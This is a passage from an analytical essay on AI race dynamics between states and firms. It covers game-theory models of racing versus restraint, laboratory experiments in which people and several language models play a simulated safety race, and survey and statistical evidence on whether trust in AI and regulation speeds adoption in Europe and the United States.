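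But a stable agreement may still be hard to reach. With a 20 percent risk, a state should hold back if it thinks its rival is at least 44 percent likely to do the same. With a 12 percent risk, just above the threshold, it needs to be more than 80 percent sure. Inspection and reassurance therefore matter most when the danger is real but moderate. Leaders also act on the risk they perceive, so a president who thinks the warnings concern "things that won't happen", as Trump put it, still faces a prisoner's dilemma.

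Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reach a similar conclusion with a different argument. They start with a prisoner's dilemma in which mutual restraint is worth 3 to each state, mutual racing 2, and racing alone 4. They lower the value of mutual racing to 1 to account for catastrophic risks, but racing is still the best choice. It stops being the dominant strategy only when they cut the value of racing alone from 4 to 3, which they do because they doubt that the winner would really dominate. They say the exact numbers shouldn't be given much weight, but their result depends on that cut. The essay's argument is stronger here because it applies the risk of catastrophe to a lone racer as well.

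Their reasons for expecting racing to raise the risk are more persuasive than their tables. If AI develops twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation of systems before the next replaces it. Tests that reveal a dangerous model are of little use to a state that would lose too much by stopping. Legislation and diplomacy also take time, and no advance in machine learning will by itself keep the loser of a race from starting a preventive war.

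This matters for the right-hand column of the table, which assumes that the danger is the same whether one state races or two. Suppose the risk is 20 percent if one state races and more than 29 percent if both do. Then a state does better by holding back even if its rival races. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on what to do about a rival that is certain to race, but they argue that no rival is certain to, and that a state makes its rival more likely to race by racing itself. Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, likewise denies that going fast is clearly good, "even selfishly".

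### Why the size of the disaster may not slow anyone down

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, explains why states might accelerate even when they take the danger seriously. Let $V$ be the value of AGI, $\pi$ the chance that it is safe, $D$ the loss to each state in a catastrophe and $I$ the cost of deploying. If the second state gets nothing, the payoffs are

$$\text{leader: } \pi V - (1-\pi)D - I, \qquad \text{follower: } -(1-\pi)D.$$

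Staying out gives the state no protection from the catastrophe, as with the firms that Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues modelled. The expected loss from catastrophe therefore appears in the payoffs from both leading and staying out, and it cancels. The state prefers to lead whenever $\pi V > I$, however large $D$ is.

For example, let $\pi$ be 80 percent, $I$ be 10 and $D$ be 1,000. A state would rather deploy than let its rival do so once AGI is worth more than 12.5, but deploying has a positive expected value only if AGI is worth more than 262.5. Tan calls the range between those figures the "suicide region", where a state deploys even though it expects a net loss. Doubling $D$ raises the upper figure to 512.5 and leaves the lower one unchanged, so a worse catastrophe makes the region larger.

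Tan's conclusion is consistent with the stag hunt because Tan assumes that the race is under way and that the rival will deploy if the state doesn't. That corresponds to the right-hand column of the table, where racing is the better choice at either level of risk. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, studies the choice before a race begins. By Tan's account, it finds that cooperation can be stable once the harm from misaligned AGI exceeds the advantage of moving first. The chance to cooperate may therefore shrink as states become convinced that their rivals have started.

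In Tan's model, a state that considers itself more careful than its rival has a stronger incentive to win the race, and the incentive grows with how bad it thinks a catastrophe would be. If it thinks its own AGI has an 80 percent chance of being safe and its rival's only 70 percent, being first is worth an extra 100 to it in this example. Tan attributes this reasoning to the heads of several AI companies, including Amodei.

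Tan proposes making developers forfeit a large deposit if they deploy without a safety certificate, and sharing the prize. The ideal deposit would be twice the cost of the catastrophe, which Tan admits nobody could pay. With the numbers above, the follower would need a guaranteed 49 percent of the prize for the leader to wait as long as is best for both. Inspection would reduce the pressure to rush early in a race, but a state that learned its rival was about to finish might rush out an unsafe system.

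### Would the winner really dominate?

The pressure in Tan's model comes largely from assuming that the second state gets almost nothing. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum question this. An AI thirty generations ahead of today's might overwhelm a country whose AI was only fifteen generations ahead, but not necessarily one whose AI was twenty-nine generations ahead. A rival could also stay close by stealing the leader's model or sabotaging its data centres. In 2025, AI companies were at roughly level two or three on a five-level security scale, and only the highest level would stop a determined attack by a leading state.

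James Fearon, another contributor to Kreps and Brundage's collection, doubts that AGI would cancel nuclear deterrence. To disarm a nuclear power safely, an attacker would have to find and destroy nearly all its weapons on the first attempt, without a realistic rehearsal, while the defender used decoys and moved its weapons around. So even a state with an enormous economic and conventional military lead could not safely invade a nuclear-armed rival. This is more reassuring for China or France than for a country with neither nuclear weapons nor reliable allies, and it does not rule out economic dominance.

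### Ding's argument for spreading technology rather than inventing it

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding disputes the economic part of the argument in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024). In the more familiar account of how technology shifts power between countries, a country captures a new industry early and lives off the profits. Ding argues that the largest gains come from general-purpose technologies, such as electricity, which raise productivity in many industries but only over decades. In his account, the countries that benefit most, whether or not they invented the technology, have many competent engineers and institutions that connect those engineers to ordinary firms.

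Ding supports this with the history of three industrial revolutions. Before the First World War, Germany led in chemicals, but the United States overtook Britain, helped by the wide spread of machine-based manufacturing. Late in the twentieth century, Japan excelled in consumer electronics and memory chips, and many Americans expected it to overtake the United States. It did not, and computing spread more widely through the American economy.

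Sebastian Mallaby, a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, applies similar reasoning to AI in the Council's *The AI Trilemma + Open-Weight Proliferation + the "Singularity Delusion"* (2026). A company adopting AI has to settle who is liable for mistakes and whether its customers agree to the use of their data. The country also needs data centres and power. On a visit to China, he learned of two systems that don't seem to need the best model in the world: AI cameras that inspect high-speed trains, and pollution sensors that let cities downstream pay those upstream for cleaner water.

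A country could let others spend hundreds of billions on inventing better models and concentrate on using them well. This argument is the strongest theoretical support for a third path that gives up the frontier. The Bennett School (2026), at Cambridge, adds that the arms-race metaphor harms countries other than the United States and China, since it makes AI policy look like a matter of choosing sides.

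In Ding's theory, though, countries benefit from adoption, and caution helps only where it speeds adoption up. A rule that delayed useful products would disadvantage the country that made it. A follower also needs access to the technology, which nobody could take for granted in 2026. Mallaby recounts that the US government took control of Anthropic's Mythos model that spring because of its hacking ability, and that almost nobody could use it for quite a long time. He advises Europe to protect its bargaining power by strengthening companies that others depend on, such as ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-printing machines.

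Muhaj and Kennedy (2026), in *The AI Race Will Be Won in the Market*, agree that power goes to the most widely adopted system, but they call leading performance "necessary but insufficient". They are writing about America, which wants to supply AI to other countries. A country content to be a customer does not need leading performance of its own, but it may end up regulating systems it "does not build and cannot fully steer", as the Harvard philosopher Risse puts it.

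### Whether leads compound

Ding's historical cases may be a poor guide if AI can improve itself, which electricity could not do. AI can already write code and run experiments for the next model. The company with the best AI might then improve its models fastest, which would widen its lead and speed up its research again. Mallaby calls this belief the "singularity delusion" and says it is particularly strong at Anthropic.

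A follower could be in trouble even if its lag in time never grew. Suppose it stays three months behind the leader. If capability doubles every year, the leader's AI is about 1.2 times as capable as the follower's, but if capability doubles every month, it is eight times as capable. A short lag is therefore reassuring only while progress is fairly steady.

Google DeepMind has supplied evidence for both sides. In October 2026, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. About 88 percent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. One Gemini 4 model scored above the trend, which DeepMind attributed to more computing power and organisational investment. Yet in an interview reported by The News International on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of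 DeepMind's leaders, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains.

The two statements are compatible if AI is doing more of the work while each further improvement gets harder to find. The situation may also have changed since the October measurements, or Kavukcuoglu may have given a more favourable account than the data support. The measured result deserves more weight for now, but it describes only one laboratory. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writes that AI has been advancing "drastically fast" since roughly the summer, and gives this as a reason to slow down.

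The followers remain close to the leaders, which is also evidence that leads have not compounded so far. Colin Kahl, a former Pentagon official, writes in Foreign Affairs that American firms control about 70 percent of the world's AI computing power and Chinese firms about 10 percent. Even so, Raschka's comparison in December put the best open-weight model, which is Chinese, only 93 days behind the frontier. Mallaby said in June that Chinese models were eight months behind. These figures use different measures, so they don't show that the gap has closed by five months. But neither suggests that a sevenfold advantage in computing power has produced an unassailable lead. The gap could be larger if the leading laboratories are keeping much stronger models to themselves.

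Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that a runaway lead might not benefit the leading state. Dominance requires somebody to stay in control of the AI, and staying in control becomes harder when each system quickly builds a stronger one.

### Fast development with cautious release

A state that fears compounding leads could develop AI at full speed and be cautious only about releasing it. *The AI Trilemma*, which Mallaby and his colleague Sebastian Elbaum published in Foreign Affairs in February 2026, describes three conflicting American goals: staying ahead of China, reassuring an anxious public and keeping innovation alive. In the interview, Mallaby proposes a federal authority that would have to test every frontier model before release, much as regulators test medicines. If a model gave useful help with a bioweapon or a cyberattack, its developer couldn't release it but could keep building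 the next one.

The national-security objection to testing models before release is that a model gives a country little advantage until its armed forces and companies use it. Mallaby can't easily dismiss this, since he thinks adoption decides the race. If China is eight months behind, two months of testing would use up a quarter of the American lead. The government could give its own agencies early access, but the rest of the economy would still have to wait.

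Mallaby is more worried about Chinese models, a danger that American testing can't remove. He expects China to match Mythos fairly soon and release the result as an open-weight model, which would make it available to criminals everywhere. An American release rule would then allow several months to repair vulnerable software. To get more than that, he would accept somewhat looser controls on chip exports to China in exchange for a joint agreement, and he cites the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as a precedent.

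## Laboratory experiments: how people and AI models behave in a simulated race

Game theorists usually assume that players work out which choice serves them best. Experimenters can instead observe what people do in a small race for real money. For *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited people online, paired them and asked each to run a company racing the other's for "technological supremacy".

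### The rules of the race

In every round, the two companies choose Safe or Unsafe development at the same time. Safe moves a company forward by 1 step and Unsafe by 1.5. Unsafe also pays more straight away. A company that chooses Unsafe against a Safe rival earns 2.4 units, while the rival gets 0.6. Each company earns 2 units if both choose Unsafe and 1 unit if both choose Safe. The race lasts at least five rounds. From then on it has a 20 percent chance of ending after each round, so the average race lasts nine rounds. The company with the most steps wins 100 units, worth £2, and tied companies split the prize.

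The cost of speed comes at the end, when the winner may suffer a setback that wipes out everything it earned in the race. The chance of a setback is

$$\text{maximum risk} \times \frac{\text{Unsafe rounds}}{\text{all rounds}},$$

where the maximum risk is 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. The loser keeps its earnings from the rounds and faces no setback, however recklessly it played.

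Suppose the maximum risk is 60 percent and the race ends after five rounds. One company plays Safe throughout and takes 5 steps. Its rival plays Unsafe in the first round and Safe after that, so it takes 5.5 steps and wins. The rival earns 6.4 units from the rounds and 100 from the prize but has a 12 percent chance of losing it all, so its expected payoff is 93.6 units. The company that always played Safe gets 4.6. If both had played Safe throughout, each would have received 55.

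Cutting one corner at the start is therefore worth about 39 units, more than a third of the prize. The game has no customers, but if it did, they would have to pay a company roughly that much for a spotless safety record to remove the temptation.

The table shows what one company can expect to earn, in units, over a race of average length.

| | Maximum risk 10% | Maximum risk 60% | Maximum risk 90% |
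|---|---|---|---|
| Both companies always Safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Both companies always Unsafe | 61 | 27 | 7 |
| Always Unsafe against a rival that is always Safe | 109 | 49 | 12 |
| Always Safe against a rival that is always Unsafe | 5 | 5 | 5 |

When the maximum risk is 10 percent, two fast companies do slightly better than two careful ones, so there is little reason to be careful. At 60 or 90 percent, two companies that race both lose heavily, but a careful company with a fast rival gets almost nothing. This resembles the stag hunt between states, except that a company that plays Unsafe once and then Safe still beats one that always plays Safe. Always playing Safe is therefore not an equilibrium at any of the three risk levels.

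A company that comes second can even do better than the winner. If it starts Safe and then copies a rival that always plays Unsafe, it stays half a step behind to the end and never faces the setback. At a maximum risk of 90 percent, its expected payoff is 16.6 units, compared with 11.8 for the winner. This result depends on the game's unrealistic rule that only winners can be harmed, whereas a catastrophe in Gan's model ruins every lab.

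### What people did

Of the 471 people who signed up, 340 finished. The main analysis covers 2,888 decisions by 338 players in 172 pairs.

Fernández Domingos and Han registered two hypotheses before collecting data, and the results supported neither. They expected people to be more careful when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60, but players chose Unsafe about 56 percent of the time in both groups. Before the race, they also measured how much people liked risky gambles. They expected this to be linked to how people played, but found no link.

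After seeing these results, the researchers added the group with a maximum risk of 10 percent. This group played Unsafe 64 percent of the time, significantly more than the other two groups in a simple comparison. Still, raising the maximum risk ninefold reduced Unsafe play by only about eight percentage points. The small prize, £2 in total, may partly explain this.

Fernández Domingos and Han then searched the data for patterns they had not predicted, which are more likely to be flukes than predicted ones. The clearest was that players who had just played Safe had about 1.8 times the odds of switching to Unsafe if their rival had just played Unsafe. The effect is smaller and narrowly misses statistical significance (p = 0.057) in the regression they had planned beforehand, which allows for some pairs being more aggressive than others. The data therefore give more support to the idea that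 two players drift into fast or slow play together than to the idea that they copy each other move by move.

The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. In the fullest version of the analysis, each step of lead cuts the odds of playing Unsafe by about a quarter when both players have just played Safe. This result is barely significant (p = 0.048), and it is no longer significant (p = 0.113) if the analysis leaves out each player's opening move. Among players who had just played Unsafe themselves, the estimated effect is slightly in the opposite direction.

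Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, reanalysed the data and found that winners had played Unsafe 16 percentage points more often than losers. The rules guarantee a gap in this direction, because both companies play the same number of rounds and each Unsafe choice adds half a step, so the company with more Unsafe choices always wins. The size of the gap does show that a small difference can decide such a race, since 16 points is about one and a half rounds out of nine. The gap isn't evidence that speed wins in a real market, or even that the winners earned more after setbacks.

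The result about rivals matters more for the third path. If developers respond to each other as these players seem to have done, one developer's haste makes the other hastier, and its restraint may spread too. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues predict something similar for a firm that credibly commits to caution. However, Fernández Domingos and Han did not control how rivals behaved, and they warn against treating their estimates as causal. A better test would pair people with a computer that always played Safe and measure how many also played Safe and how many took the prize.

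### AI models in the same race

Pham and colleagues had seven language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic play the same two-player game, each against a copy of itself. Several were small, cheap versions, and none is among the strongest models of December 2026. The percentages in the table cover the first five rounds.

| Player | Unsafe choices | Typical behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% | Mostly Safe at every risk level |
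| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% | Mostly Safe; the rival's last move is the best predictor |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% | Nearly always Unsafe when the risk is low, nearly never when it is high |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% | No dominant pattern |
| People | 56% | Very varied; the rival's last move is the best predictor |
| Three Gemini Flash models | 73–83% | Mostly Unsafe, but less so as the risk rises |

Claude Opus 5 adjusted to the level of risk in the way that earns two identical players the most, while people hardly adjusted. At a maximum risk of 10 percent, two fast companies earn slightly more than two careful ones, and at 90 percent they earn far less.

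GPT-5.4-nano came closest to the human average, but that doesn't make it a good stand-in for people. Pham and colleagues sorted the races into eleven common patterns of play. Human players showed all eleven, while 95 percent of GPT-5-nano's races fell into three. A simulated industry made up of copies of one model would miss most of the variety in how people compete.

Pham and colleagues also added a line to the prompt that described the company's executive as more or less willing to take risks. The models' rate of Unsafe play was 50 to 98 percentage points higher with the boldest description than with the most cautious, depending on the model. Among people, attitudes to risk had almost no relation to Unsafe play. So a simulated company's caution may come largely from the wording of its instructions rather than the competition.

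It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. When tested, another small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time but worked out expected payoffs correctly only 17 percent of the time. This result doesn't directly apply to larger models such as Claude Opus 5, but it shows that a model can make sensible-looking moves without being able to do the calculations behind them.

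Economists disagree about whether more competitors make a race more dangerous, and the multiplayer version doesn't resolve the question. Pham and colleagues ran it only with OpenAI's two small models. With three, four and five players, GPT-5-nano played Unsafe 16, 27 and 22 percent of the time, and GPT-5.4-nano 84, 87 and 84 percent. Neither model's rate rose or fell steadily as players were added. Adding players also changed the payoffs in each round, so even a steady trend would be hard to attribute to competition alone.

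Position in the race mattered for one of the two models. GPT-5-nano played Unsafe 33 percent of the time when it was last and 20 percent when it was leading, which fits the idea that players take more risks when they fall behind. But when the prompt described a bold executive, it played Unsafe more often when leading, 63 percent of the time against 50 percent when last, probably because Unsafe play had put it in the lead. The human results on position are also hard to interpret, because players who were ahead got there by playing Unsafe more often.

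### Adding talk, a regulator and customers

Real companies can negotiate, answer to regulators and win customers with a good reputation. Fernández Domingos and Han suggest that future experiments add monitoring, liability and coordinated slowdowns. The closest existing experiments have mostly used language models instead of people.

Chupilkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, studied how communication affects the chance of conflict. The game is about war, but its incentives are similar to those of an AI race. In each period, two players choose whether to attack or do nothing. Attacking a peaceful rival is the best outcome for the attacker, mutual peace is better than mutual attack, and one attack ends the game. Four models each played 20 games under every set of conditions. Without communication, 65 percent of the games ended in war. When players could send non-binding public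 messages, the figure fell to 42.5 percent.

Nearly all of the wars began in the first period, but players could read each other's messages only from the second period on. This timing suggests that most of the improvement came from the prospect of talking rather than from anything the players said. The result may well not apply to AI developers, but if it does, a standing channel between them could be useful even before they agree on anything.

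Adding a third player raised the share of wars to 81.3 percent. Part of this rise comes from having more potential attackers, since any one player can start a war. When Chupilkin told two players that the game would last exactly ten periods, every game ended in war. An agreement to slow down may be similarly fragile if each side knows when it will expire.

*Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) examines Intelligence Rising, a tabletop exercise in which participants play the United States, China and AI developers, and can bargain with each other. The exercise is much closer to real politics than a choice between two buttons, but so much happens in each session that it is difficult to tell which feature of the game produced the outcome.

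In *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?*, Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2025) had two older models, GPT-4o and Mistral Large, play a developer, a regulator and a user. The developer earns 4, before any costs or fines, if the user trusts and adopts its AI. Making the AI safe costs 0.5, and a strict regulator fines an unsafe developer 1.5. When the user adopts the AI, a safe developer therefore earns 3.5 whether the regulator is strict or lenient, while an unsafe one earns 2.5 under a strict regulator and 4 under a lenient one.

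In one version, users can see the regulator's reputation and trust the AI only if the regulator is strict. The developer needs strict regulation to sell anything, but its sales don't depend on whether its own product is safe, so the fine is what makes safety profitable. This fits the third path's argument for institutional control better than the hope that customers will seek out the more careful company. The game has only one developer, so users can't choose a more careful one.

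The two models also differed when they played a single round of this version. Showing users the regulator's reputation encouraged trust, enforcement and safe development with GPT-4o, but trust stayed low with Mistral Large. The payoffs were the same for both models, so Buscemi and colleagues' results don't show which reaction to expect from real users.

The simulation in *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) is the setting most like a real market. Six AI companies compete for 51 groups of customers over 40 monthly rounds, and each divides its budget among research, safety and product work. Spending on safety makes accidents less likely. Accidents attract bad press, which prompts some customers to look at other suppliers, and funders also consider a company's accident record. Companies in the simulation can therefore make money by being cautious, as advocates of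 a third path expect.

The simulation also includes a reason why companies might underinvest in safety. Late in a run, organisations make up a larger share of customers, and they need safety more than its weight in the published benchmarks reflects. A company that aims for high scores then spends too little on safety. The researchers set those needs by hand, so this mismatch is an assumption about the market rather than a finding.

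Dave and colleagues used the simulation to study whether benchmarks should keep their questions secret. They did not test whether the more careful companies gained customers. Researchers could test this by giving one company a permanently larger safety budget and tracking its market share. The result would depend heavily on how much the simulated customers cared about safety, which researchers would have to learn from real customers.

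## Surveys: whether trust makes people and firms adopt AI faster

Pollsters have asked people in dozens of countries about AI, and many conclude that trust drives adoption. *Trust in tech companies dropped globally* (Jones, 2026) reports that view from researchers at Edelman, a public relations firm. The third path would benefit only if safety rules made people trust AI and that trust made them use it more. Surveys show that people who trust AI use it more, but they give little evidence that safety rules cause the trust or that trust causes the use.

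### People who trust AI use it more

The largest study, *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025), surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries. It came from the University of Melbourne, with funding from the professional services firm KPMG. The study defined trust as willingness to rely on an AI system's output or share information with it. By that measure, 46 percent of people trusted AI, though 66 percent deliberately used it at least every few months.

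The correlation between trust and use was 0.48, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Trust therefore statistically accounts for about 23 percent (0.48 squared) of the variation in use. Use had a similar correlation, 0.45, with the belief that current rules make AI safe.

Gillespie and colleagues also modelled what predicts trust. The strongest predictor, with a coefficient of 0.62, combined belief in current safeguards with confidence in the organisations that develop and use AI. Expected benefits came next at 0.23, and worry about risks had a coefficient of only −0.08. This looks like strong support for institutional control. But the model goes on to predict whether people accept AI in society, not whether they use it, and institutions have a smaller lead there. Adding the direct effect to the effect through trust gives

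$$0.62 \times 0.43 + 0.17 = 0.44$$

for institutions and

$$0.23 \times 0.43 + 0.22 = 0.32$$

for benefits. When the researchers modelled AI use at work, the strongest predictor was AI literacy, which covers training, knowledge and confidence with the tools.

Respondents answered all the questions in one sitting, and the researchers say that their data can't establish causes. People who feel good about AI may trust it, use it and think well of the law without any of these causing the others. Using AI may also create trust. Respondents' opinions of the rules are weak evidence about the rules themselves, since 83 percent didn't know of any law or policy on AI in their own country. In the Czech Republic, where the AI Act applies, the figure was 95 percent.

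### Trust fell while use grew

Organisations' reported use of AI rose between 2022 and 2024 while trust in AI fell, which suggests that distrust is not the main obstacle to adoption. In the 17 countries that Gillespie and colleagues surveyed in both years, the share of people willing to rely on AI fell from 52 to 43 percent, and the share worried about it rose from 49 to 62 percent. Over the same period, the share of employees who said their organisation used AI rose from 34 to 71 percent.

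More recent American data show something similar. *The AI Trust Report* (Laughlin, 2026), published by the polling company Morning Consult, found that the share of Americans using chatbots rose from 31 percent in May 2024 to 49 percent in April 2026. Net trust, the share of people who trust a brand minus the share who distrust it, fell from an average of 12 points for ten leading AI brands in October 2025 to 8.5 by April 2026, while use kept rising. The share of Americans who did not trust AI at all rose from 27 percent in August 2025 to 36 percent in May 2026.

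Research World's *Trusting the Machine, Fearing the Consequences* describes a survey of nearly 40,000 people in 44 countries, in which AI use worldwide rose from 62 percent in 2025 to 74 percent in 2026. The article still argues that consumers' concerns are blocking deeper adoption.

In Japan, trust and use rose together. ChatGPT and Google's Gemini each increased their share of users by about 15.5 percentage points in a year, according to Laughlin. Trust may have attracted the new users, or they may have come to trust the products after finding them reliable. Surveying the same people over several years could show which came first, but Gillespie and colleagues drew a new sample each time.

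Trust could still matter a great deal. AI became far more capable between 2022 and 2024, and people might have adopted it even faster if they had trusted it. The usual measures of use are also crude, because they count somebody who asks a chatbot for a recipe every few months the same as somebody who lets AI handle customers' money. The second use probably requires more trust, and Technopolis Group expects the largest gains in sensitive fields such as finance and healthcare.

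Healthcare doesn't obviously fit that expectation. Gillespie and colleagues randomly assigned each respondent to questions about one kind of AI or about AI in general. In the healthcare group, 52 percent trusted the technology, compared with 44 percent in the generative AI group. Yet only 18 percent had any experience of healthcare AI, against 50 percent for generative AI. Patients don't choose their hospital's software, so the public's trust may have little influence on how fast healthcare AI spreads.

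### Whether the trusting countries are the regulated ones

The table gives results for eight of the countries in Gillespie and colleagues' survey, in order of trust.

| Country | Trust AI | Use AI at least every few months | Consider current rules adequate |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | 76% | 92% | 73% |
| China | 68% | 89% | 69% |
| Hungary | 54% | 50% | 45% |
| United Kingdom | 42% | 52% | 33% |
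| United States | 41% | 53% | 29% |
| France | 33% | 51% | 32% |
| Germany | 32% | 51% | 33% |
| Finland | 25% | 55% | 23% |

China has binding rules for generative AI, but India had no comprehensive AI law and ranked second in trust, behind Nigeria. The AI Act covers Germany, France and Finland, and people there trusted AI less than Americans did. Hungarians were twice as likely as Finns to trust AI but slightly less likely to use it.

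In Germany, the share of people who considered the rules adequate fell from 41 to 31 percent between 2022 and 2024, on the questions common to both surveys. The EU negotiated and passed the AI Act during those years, so the fall suggests that passing a law isn't enough to win trust. It doesn't show how enforcement will affect trust, because most of the Act's duties had not yet taken effect.

The differences between rich and poor countries are less certain than they look in the table. The survey was online, and 87 percent of the Indian respondents had a university degree. Gillespie and colleagues found that the differences remained after they allowed for age and education. But the *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual review from Stanford University's HAI institute, cites whole-population data in which AI use is higher in richer countries.

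Germany and the United States are easier to compare, because both are rich and only one has the AI Act. In Edelman's *Trust and Artificial Intelligence at a Crossroads* (2025), a poll in five countries, 16 percent of Germans embraced the growing use of AI and 42 percent rejected it, compared with 17 and 49 percent of Americans. In the same poll, 38 percent of German employees used AI at work at least weekly, compared with 37 percent in both the United States and Britain. Any effect of the Act on German attitudes or habits was too small to stand out in this poll. Enthusiasm also predicted use poorly elsewhere. In China 54 percent embraced AI, compared with 35 percent in Brazil, but about 60 percent of employees in both countries used it weekly.

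Europe does better in polls about trust in regulators. In Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* (2025), a median of 53 percent of adults across 25 countries trusted the EU to regulate AI effectively, compared with 37 percent for the United States and 27 percent for China. Pew interviewed 28,333 people in early 2025, according to Axios' *Americans lead the world in AI anxiety* (2025). Pew's finding is the best survey evidence for the third path's claim to legitimacy.

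But people can trust a regulator and still distrust the technology. Pew Research Center found that at least about two-thirds of Germans trusted their own country to regulate AI. In data reported by Stanford HAI, only 31 percent of Americans trusted their government to regulate it responsibly, the lowest share of any country. Yet Americans were more likely than Germans to trust AI itself, and about equally likely to use it. Greece is under the same AI Act as Germany, but only 22 percent of Greeks trusted their country to regulate AI. Trust in European regulation may therefore matter more in negotiations over international rules than in the market for AI products.

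### What people say they would choose

A supplier that hopes to profit from caution also needs customers to prefer it to its rivals, because greater trust in AI as a whole would help every supplier.

In Gillespie and colleagues' survey, 83 percent of people said safeguards would make them more willing to trust an AI system. The right to keep their data out of the system was the most popular safeguard, at 86 percent. Assurance by an independent third party, the item closest to certification, was the least popular, at 74 percent. None of the safeguards came with a price, delay or loss of quality in the survey, so respondents had little reason to reject them. Employees' behaviour suggests that they often put convenience ahead of safeguards. Most of those who used AI at work chose free public tools over ones their employer provided, and 48 percent admitted uploading company information to public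 tools.

A choice experiment would come closer to a real purchase. Researchers would show managers pairs of AI products that differed at random in price, accuracy, certification and legal liability, and ask them to pick one. If adding certification increased the number of managers choosing a product as much as a 10 percent price cut did, it would be worth roughly 10 percent of the price to them. The managers would still not be spending real money. Researchers could compare the result with Gan's calculation, in which a moderately cautious laboratory needs about 70 percent more basic business to do as well as its rivals.

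Ratings of individual brands also offer some evidence about the choice between suppliers. In March and April 2026, by Laughlin's figures, 17 percent of Americans trusted Anthropic, 9 percent distrusted it and 73 percent had no opinion. For OpenAI, 32 percent trusted it and 23 percent distrusted it. Among people with an opinion, about 65 percent trusted Anthropic and 58 percent trusted OpenAI. Anthropic, which presents itself as safety-minded, therefore had a small advantage over OpenAI, but both trailed Gemini at 72 percent and Microsoft's Copilot at 70 percent. Google and Microsoft were well known long before they sold chatbots, and familiarity may matter more than a reputation for caution. Only 13 percent of Americans agreed that AI companies sincerely want to limit the harm their products do.

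Business buyers have more reason to examine a supplier. In a 2024 survey by Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, 46 percent of buyers switching suppliers named security and safety as a reason. The market has changed a great deal since then. "Security and safety" also combines protection of the buyer's own data with safeguards against wider dangers, and buyers have less reason to pay for those safeguards.

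Some buyers may care more about where their data goes than how carefully a developer tested its model. In a poll reported by The Next Web, over three in four people considered it important that their data stay in their home country. People could also rate Chinese AI highly without wanting to give it their data. The preference for keeping data at home could help European suppliers, but an American company can at least partly meet it by storing data in Europe.

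### Business adoption in Europe and the United States

Official statistics are a better test of Technopolis Group's prediction than opinion polls because they record what firms say they do with AI. The Brussels Times' *One-fifth of EU businesses use AI technologies* reports figures from Eurostat, the EU's statistics agency, showing that 20 percent of EU firms used AI in 2025, up 6.5 percentage points in a year and nearly twice the figure Csernatoni cited. The American rate was 19.8 percent on 3 May 2026, according to Digital Watch's *US Census Bureau reports higher AI adoption among larger firms*.

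The two agencies count different things, so the apparent tie is not a like-for-like comparison. Eurostat covers firms with at least 10 employees and counts those that use at least one AI technology, such as software that analyses text or generates images. The Census Bureau covers businesses of all sizes. It asks whether the business used AI in any of its functions in the last two weeks, a question reproduced in the NC Department of Commerce's *How North Carolina Businesses Are Using Artificial Intelligence*.

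The size of the firms surveyed makes a large difference to the reported adoption rate, because bigger firms use AI more, as the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) shows. In a hypothetical country, 80 percent of firms are tiny and 17 percent of those use AI, while 30 percent of the larger ones do. The rate for all firms is 19.6 percent, but an agency that left out the tiny ones would report 30 percent. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* found a similar pattern in the US, where the 18 percent of firms that used AI in the winter of 2025–26 accounted for 32 percent of employment.

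The wording of a survey question can affect measured adoption as much as a year of growth does. Until November 2025, the Census Bureau asked only about AI used in "producing goods or services". The Federal Reserve (2026) calculates that adoption on that question had risen by 3.9 percentage points, or 68 percent, in a year, which implies a rate of a little under 10 percent. The bureau then widened the question to any business function, and by the end of 2025 the rate was about 18 percent.

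If the Census Bureau counted only firms with at least 10 employees, its figure would probably be well above 20 percent. However, the European figure is older, and adoption there was growing quickly. The United States is probably still ahead among comparable firms, but we can't tell from these data by how much. The data show no sign of the faster adoption that Technopolis Group predicts for Europe. Nor do they show that the AI Act has stopped firms from using AI, since the European rate has risen from 8.1 percent in 2023, according to Gruppo TIM's *The use of artificial intelligence (AI) technologies in the European Union* (2026). The predicted effect may also take longer to appear, because most of the Act's duties for sensitive uses were not yet in force in 2025.

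Comparing countries within the EU avoids the problem of differing definitions, because Eurostat's surveys use the same ones in every country. The AI Act also applies to all of these countries. The table sets Eurostat's figures beside the trust figures from Gillespie and colleagues.

| Country | Firms using AI, 2025 | People who trust AI, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Denmark | 42% | 41% |
| Finland | 38% | 25% |
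| Sweden | 35% | 36% |
| Italy | 16% | 40% |
| Poland | 8% | 41% |
| Romania | 5% | 45% |

These countries are mostly from the top and bottom of Eurostat's ranking, so they can't show how trust and adoption relate across the whole EU. But Finns trusted AI less than anyone else in the 47-country survey, and Finnish firms are among the most likely in Europe to use it. Firms in Denmark are eight times as likely to use AI as firms in Romania, although the same Act covers both countries and Romanians trust AI slightly more than Danes do.

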